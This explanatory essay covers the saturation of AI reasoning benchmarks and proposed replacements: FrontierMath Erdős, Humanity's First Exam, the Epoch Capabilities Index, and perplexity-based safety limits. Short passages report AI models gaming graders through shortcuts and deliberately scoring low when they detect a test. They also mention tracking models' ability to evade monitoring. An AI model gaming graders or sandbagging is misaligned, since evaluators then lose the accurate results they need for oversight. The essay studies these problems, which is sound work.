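Repairing a benchmark or writing new questions doesn't help much if models have mastered the kind of task it contains. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Greg Burnham argues that an old recipe for reasoning tests no longer works. Such tests used only text, were easy to grade, and had tasks that expert humans could do within several hours and better than the models. Burnham thinks a new test must give up at least one of these features.

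| Feature given up | What a test can use instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Pictures, diagrams and video games | More work to create the material |
| Short tasks | Long games or large software projects | Time and computing power |
| Easy grading | Articles, proofs or other work that experts judge | Expert time for each new model |
| Experts who beat the models | Unsolved problems, or tasks with no known best result | No answer key, and some tasks may be impossible |

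One of Burnham's examples adds pictures to an otherwise classic test. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Burnham thinks all four directions are far from exhausted. This was reasonable in May, but images alone may not keep a test hard for long. More than half the questions in Humanity's First Exam include images, and by November the best models answered at least 96% of the whole set correctly on a single try.

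### Long tasks

A long task tests whether a model can plan, notice its own mistakes and keep track of its work. Burnham suggests long series of card games, where a player should learn from one game to the next, and software projects such as a compiler as fast and reliable as those people use. (A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run.)

Long inputs do not necessarily keep a test difficult. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one benchmark that filled a model's working memory with data, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

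Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so tests usually include few of them, and chance has a large effect on the results. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for instance, had a very wide confidence interval. An agent with many hours to work also has more opportunities to find a way around the grader.

### Work that experts judge

Most professional work has no single correct answer, so OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, has experts compare a model's work with a person's. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them from their own work. A task might call for a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation choose the better piece of work or call it a tie, without being told who produced which.

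When GDPval launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied about 48% of comparisons with human work. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. Such a result is closer to what an employer wants to know than an exam score. But GDPval also has a ceiling, because once a model nearly always beats the human work, a better model can't score much higher. Evaluators could then have the experts compare the models' work directly.

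Expert judgment is also noisy. In OpenAI's study, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with an expert on 66%. The automated grader is much cheaper, but developers could tune their models to get high grades from it for work that an expert would not rate highly.

Judging mathematical proofs depends less on taste, but it still takes a long time. In the second round of First Proof, thirty referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts have to repeat this effort for every new system.

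Burnham suggests evaluating models through judging that already takes place. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same rules as the students' work. Burnham proposes similar tests in which models try to win a best-paper award or publish a law review article. These tests would use standards that people have developed over decades, but they would take up the judges' time. A single prize is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds.

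### Unsolved problems

Skuse observes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that hard problems with clean, simple answers are becoming difficult to find. Evaluators can use unsolved problems instead, because they have no existing answers to leak. But evaluators also need to know how often models fail, and companies usually announce only their successes. OpenAI did report that its October 2026 results came from about 4,000 problems, but Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts it had used.

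#### FrontierMath Open Problems

One way to grade an unsolved problem is to ask for something that is hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of such problems, each with its own checking program. For example, a program can test whether a set of whole numbers solves an equation, even if nobody knows a solution. Epoch AI runs leading models on each problem four times. It removes a problem from the benchmark once anyone solves it, so models do not get percentage scores.

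This excludes most mathematics, which requires general proofs. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its checking programs could accept. Epoch AI sells access to the programs to help pay for the project, and by July 2026 only OpenAI had bought it.

The checking programs can be faulty too. In July, Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems but removed two whose programs might have missed correct solutions. It also removed a problem about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points, because the problem was not notable enough. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that this was the first problem in the benchmark that AI solved.

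It can also be hard to decide whether humans or AI should get credit for a solution. In August, Epoch AI classed one problem as solved by humans because the mathematicians could not separate their ideas from the AI's. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but had not worked alone.

#### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős asks for proofs in Lean, so it isn't restricted to problems whose answers are easily checked objects. Its problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or studied. In August 2026 the site had 652 unsolved problems, which varied widely in difficulty. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting, and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős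 problems of this quality.

A model must prove or disprove each conjecture. A checking program called Comparator confirms that the model has proved the original statement without adding assumptions, then checks every step again on a separate system. This leaves little room for models to game the grader or for referees to disagree. But someone still has to write the conjecture correctly in Lean. Google DeepMind's library supplied 50 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

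Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1.

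Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or a different setup. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

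Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but the largest number doubles with each number added. Some other sets of the same size have a somewhat smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

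One of Astra's solutions to Problem 1 came during the official run but did not count because of a mistake in the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. After recalculating the costs, Epoch AI excluded this solution, which had cost $405. Astra's failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have paced its work differently if it had been given its true budget.

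The official scores barely separate the models. On a test of 68 problems, the difference between solving two and solving none could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.5). The repeated attempts are better evidence of Astra's ability. It solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models failed both problems in their single attempts. A very hard test can therefore have the same weakness as a saturated one, since most models get the same score.

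The official run cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other problems.

A model can fail even when it has the right mathematical idea. An earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. The scores therefore measure both mathematical ability and the ability to write formal proofs within a budget.

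#### Solutions since the launch

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned the solutions in training.

Future models might have seen solutions to some of the problems in training, so Epoch AI plans to set aside the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all the models on the rest. For a model trained on data from November 2026, that could leave 51 problems or fewer.

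This prevents leaked solutions from raising a score, but it also removes the easier problems, since those are the ones already solved. Astra's official score on the remaining 51 would be zero, because both problems it solved would be gone. A later model that also scored zero might be better or worse than Astra. Epoch AI suggests that failures on the solved problems could still be informative. If a new model fails a problem that an older one solved, even though the new model may have seen the solution in training, it is probably weaker at mathematics.

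### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because individual benchmarks keep becoming saturated, evaluators also combine them. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Some school exams use a similar method to compare pupils who answered different questions.

Epoch AI describes each model by its ability, C, and each benchmark by its difficulty, D, and slope, α. The expected score is

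1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model, C, scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts C about 14 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 below the hard test's. Model B is therefore about 28 points ahead of model A, even though they took different tests.

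In practice, these links come from many models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

The slope shows why some tests saturate faster than others. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

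| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more clearly, but only over a narrow range. WeirdML remains useful for longer.

Scores on the index are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other models' scores to match. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

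#### What the index inherits from its tests

The index cannot fully correct for faulty tests. If wrong answer keys lower every model's score by a similar amount, the main effect is to raise the test's estimated difficulty, and the ranking changes little. Faults that limit only the strongest models distort the ranking more. For example, if wrong keys hold an otherwise perfect model to 80% on a test with a slope of 0.1, the formula places that model only 14 points above the test's difficulty, however much better it really is. Scores on other benchmarks may raise the model's estimated ability, but the faulty test will still keep the estimate too low.

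Epoch AI warns that the index overestimates models whose developers have trained for particular benchmarks, and that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using scores from independent leaderboards, but it still relies on developers' reports for some older benchmarks.

A single number also hides specialization, since two models with the same index value can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

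The index does not remove the need for new tests either. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. As the best models pass 90% on more benchmarks, fewer tests help to place them on the index. But Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty while nearly every model still scores close to zero.

### Humanity's First Exam

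Evaluators can also distinguish models by checking how consistently each one succeeds. Humanity's First Exam does this with 544 questions about simple tasks, such as counting objects, following an arrow or reading text in a picture. Kelly (2026) announced it for Google on November 24 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

The questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as names or the layout of a picture. Each model answers every question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues use these answers to estimate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

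This rule is much stricter than an ordinary average. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score on that question is 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is only 33%. A group's result is the product of the figures for its four questions.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
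| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models average only 86% when they have to be consistent, and the gap between the first and fifth widens from 2.2 to 11.9 points.

The strict rule widens the confidence intervals, but it widens the gap between the first and fifth models more. If the two models' results are independent, that gap grows from about 1.9 standard errors to 3.0, so the strict rule separates them more clearly. The gap between the first and second models is still only about 1.6 standard errors, so their order could be due to chance.

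The strict rule recovers information because an average doesn't distinguish a model that always fails the same few questions from one that occasionally fails many different ones. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly fails the same questions each time. It gets 97.8% of single answers right, and its chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row is 97.5%. For the older GPT-6 Astra, the figure falls from 96.8% to 94.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra's one-point lead on a single try therefore grows to nine points over a whole group.

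These scores do not measure how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Of the 18 models tested, 16 were released after the questions were finished, so most were not used to select them.

People also get some of the questions wrong. Four people answered the original question in each group without a calculator or other tools, and Kelly and colleagues removed any group where fewer than three were right. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining questions, below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the other three questions in each group or ask them to repeat their answers, so there is no human score for consistency.

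SimpleBench, an earlier test of simple questions, has already lost much of its purpose. It reported that people scored 83.7%, based on nine participants, and the best model scored 81.9%. Its website has since crossed out the claim that people outperform every model.

Requiring consistency also increases the effect of test errors on scores. If 1% of the answer keys were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 4% of the groups would contain at least one, and a perfect solver would fail almost all of those groups. Kelly and colleagues therefore checked the questions carefully and discarded 115 of the 251 groups that had passed the human test. Refusals also have a larger effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of its attempts, but this lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points.

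## Is benchmarking a contest between evaluators and models?

Models will probably master the replacement tests too. Some people therefore see benchmarking as a contest that evaluators cannot win for long. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people use a benchmark to judge models, developers try to raise their scores on it.
2. These efforts raise scores partly by improving the models and partly through flaws in the test.
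3. Either way, the best models end up with similar scores and the test stops separating them.
4. Every fixed benchmark that matters is therefore temporary.

Developers clearly compete on well-known tests. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion "Are AI benchmarks doomed?", Greg Burnham calls ARC-AGI somewhat "bench-maxed" and contrasts it with Epoch AI's own chess puzzles, which developers presumably care less about and where models have made halting progress.

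But a test can become saturated without this attention. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and the number of developer reports that used a benchmark, once they had allowed for its age. Epoch AI's MirrorCode is a clearer case. It asks a model to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy whose code the model cannot read. Tom Adamczewski, who developed it, says that models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out, so no developer could have been aiming for a high score on it. (Models may still have seen the original programs' code in training.)

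Benchmark scores rise because of both model ability and benchmark flaws, and the mix varies widely. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, although Anthropic had no access to the private ones. Baidu's ERNIE base model, however, could recite 96% of HumanEval.

The third premise is the weakest, because flaws don't always bring scores together. A leak that helps one model can put it far ahead, as it did for ERNIE, so the test separates the models but ranks them wrongly. Errors in the answer key can also stop scores from rising. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

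A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. If models keep improving, they will eventually master any fixed set of tasks within their reach, even if everyone is honest. But some benchmarks last much longer than others. GSM8K lasted about a year and a half, while ImageNet still ranked models correctly after nearly a decade of heavy use.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

People who call benchmarking adversarial may mean that question writers select questions that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam both describe this practice, so it does happen. The models play no active part in the selection, which makes a test harder at launch rather than less useful over time.

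"Contest" can also mean that developers compete with each other for rank. There is strong evidence that they do so by choosing which results to publish, as when Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. The evidence that they deliberately train on test questions is much weaker, because outsiders can rarely tell deliberate training from accidental. Competition explains only part of the rise in scores. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k's newly written problems as on the public problems that GSM1k imitates.

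The word can also mean that the models themselves look for shortcuts, which they do. In some tests built to study this behavior, they did so in more than half of their attempts. But the measured effect on ordinary benchmark scores has been small. CAISI found unearned passes in 0.3% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified, and removing successful exploits from OWE-Bench lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. So far, shortcuts are a poor explanation for saturation, although they could matter more on long tasks with weak graders.

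"Contest" fairly describes the rivalry between developers, but most tests stop being useful mainly because the models have become better.

### Mastered tests and the cost of new ones

Burnham does not consider saturation a problem, because even a benchmark that models master on the day it appears replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. Burnham also points out that GPQA, whose makers spent heavily on expert review, remained unsaturated after reasoning models arrived, although those models quickly saturated some mathematics tests.

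Adamczewski adds that the value of a benchmark may rise along with its cost. Harder tasks are more expensive to write, but knowing what AI can do also becomes more important. If only one team had an unsaturated test, that test would be very valuable.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks benchmarks are useless. However, a saturated test cannot show which leading model is better or how fast the models are still improving, which is what most people want to learn from it. Mastery may also mean less than people expected when the test was new. Adamczewski says that if someone had predicted in 2020 that AI would score 50% on questions like GPQA's, he would have expected much larger economic effects than those that followed. Burnham responds by claiming only that a model can do tasks like those in the test.

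Time may be a bigger constraint than money. A benchmark that takes six months to build can be out of date by the time it appears. Burnham suggests trying a few tasks by hand first and publishing a small early version, which shows whether the rest is worth building. AI also speeds up the work. Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his pace, though he is very uncertain about this.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

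Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which there would be little reason to expect if benchmarks measured only practice for particular tests. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones, so a good mathematics score is nearly as informative about other fields as about other mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the scores as dominated by a single dimension of general capability and calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness".

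This is good evidence that the rise in scores does not come only from separate tricks. But Epoch AI warns that the correlations are higher when a benchmark covers a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Suppose, for example, that general progress makes models' scores on two tests vary together with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the tests is the shared variance divided by the total variance, which is 100/125, or 0.8. Among models released at about the same time, the shared standard deviation might be only 2 points. The correlation then falls to 4/29, or about 0.14, although the tests are the same. Two tests can therefore correlate highly across several years of models and still disagree about which current model is best.

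A correlation also doesn't show why the scores improved together. Models may have gained an ability that carries over to new tasks, or developers may have added practice material for many kinds of task at once. Burnham suggests checking whether scores rise together on two unrelated hidden benchmarks, such as one for office work and one for video games. But he concedes that even this could mislead, because a developer might happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of them.

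### Scales without a top

A scale can avoid a ceiling by comparing models with each other. Epoch AI likens its capabilities index to the Elo ratings used in chess and notes that neither has a maximum. If a new model beats the current leader, it gets a higher score.

Epoch AI has to keep adding new tests to its scale because each test has a maximum score, even though the scale itself may not. Its list has grown to 59 benchmarks, including both the old and the corrected versions of FrontierMath.

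The distances between models on such a scale are also hard to interpret, and less trustworthy than the models' order. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a model whose chance of outscoring a rival on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These are equal steps on an Elo-type scale, but the model has not necessarily gained the same amount of mathematical ability at each step.

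MirrorCode instead keeps the kind of task the same and makes it harder. Its programs can range from utilities of a few dozen lines to, in principle, systems with tens of millions. At the time of the podcast, models could reliably do everything below the hardest programs, which had about 100,000 lines. They had rebuilt one of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Much larger programs could still be added, but someone has to build and run each new level, and the hardest attempts already used up to a billion tokens. Such a benchmark lasts because its makers keep extending it, so it doesn't contradict the claim about fixed tests.

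### When safety rules depend on a score

The argument so far depends on developers wanting high scores. When a high score would trigger expensive safeguards or a delay, developers may prefer a low one, and a model that detects it is being tested might also aim for a low score.

Developers may then choose settings that lower a model's score. GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's private problems in a single run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. A developer advertising the model would like to report 46%, but would have reason to report 29% if a rule set a limit at 40%.

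The consequences of an error also depend on what the test measures. A software test that wrongly rejects good work lowers a developer's leaderboard score by a few points, but the same fault in a test for a dangerous ability could hide that ability. OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding how to release its models, and it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

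Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests because they are mostly useful for ruling abilities out. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon. They use a knowledge test that a model with this ability would pass 95% of the time and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the estimated chance falls to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 70%. But if models in general improve until even those without the dangerous ability pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to 21%.

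Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. The company wrote in the system card that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy that Anthropic was checking for. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. Staff who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but outsiders cannot repeat the survey, and the respondents are judging their employer's product.

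According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also used a combined index like Epoch AI's. Such an index can show that progress has sped up, but not that a model lacks a particular skill, because the model may be unusually good at that skill for its overall level.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested basing safety limits on how well models predict text rather than on exam scores. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that developers should compare how well their models do this.

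The measurement uses a model that has finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text, but has had no later training. Evaluators give it text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average over N tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Lower log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss", means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

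Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers set shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures are right, they show a change that could easily fail to appear in scores on saturated exams.

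#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that using loss as a limit has serious drawbacks.

Its largest gap is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect the measurement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers Kaplan used. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

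| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. These scores come from a competitor's private index, but OpenAI's own curve supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

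Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, summarizes his point that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, avoiding the limit with almost no downside. This gaming might be hard to prove, because a strong model with a poor loss would look much like one that had received more reinforcement learning.

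David Manheim, co-author of the paper on the four forms of Goodhart's law, is less pessimistic. In the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he argues that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though a developer willing to sabotage its own result could do so trivially. The two views are compatible, because improving a perplexity score dishonestly may be difficult, but a limit gives developers a reason to make the score worse, which is easy.

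Manheim points out that losses are hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one company's system divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600. Their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75, so a limit of 0.8 would stop only the second model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard. But the companies would also have to measure the same text, and each now uses its own.

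Finally, Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to game graders. The limit could therefore make models harder to trust. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track loss, the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This closes the gap left by reinforcement learning, but developers would still have an incentive to score low. They could also get a low score by testing a finished model with a weak scaffold or too little time. Kaplan also suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies, which addresses this problem more directly because the auditors could choose the test settings themselves.

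### Secrecy and openness

Secrecy keeps questions out of training data and makes a benchmark a less attractive target, so Burnham wants some tests to stay "moderately secret" and fairly obscure. But secrecy also keeps out the people who might find mistakes. Auditors would also help with this conflict, which affects every kind of test.

Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified were public, so their answers leaked, but outside researchers could also examine them and publish what was wrong. FrontierMath was mostly private, and errors in 42% of its problems went largely unnoticed for well over a year. The errors came to light partly because OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, had access to the problems.

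OpenAI's perplexity figures have the same weakness, because they come from a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase that outsiders cannot inspect. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but neither can check. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

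Evaluators can reduce the conflict by publishing a small random sample of problems. If 42% of a benchmark's problems are faulty, a sample of ten will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Experts still have to recognize the fault, which FrontierMath's reviewers often failed to do, but many more people could try. The sample must be random because if makers choose their best problems, the benchmark will look better than it is.

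Evaluators can also publish a private test once it no longer separates the leading models. Outsiders could then check the old scores, and developers would gain little by training on the answers. But the test would become less reliable for comparing weaker models, which FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, can still separate. Tests of dangerous abilities may never be safe to publish, because the questions and answers could help someone do harm. For those tests, the best substitute is independent auditors with full access, if they can publish their conclusions without the developer's permission.
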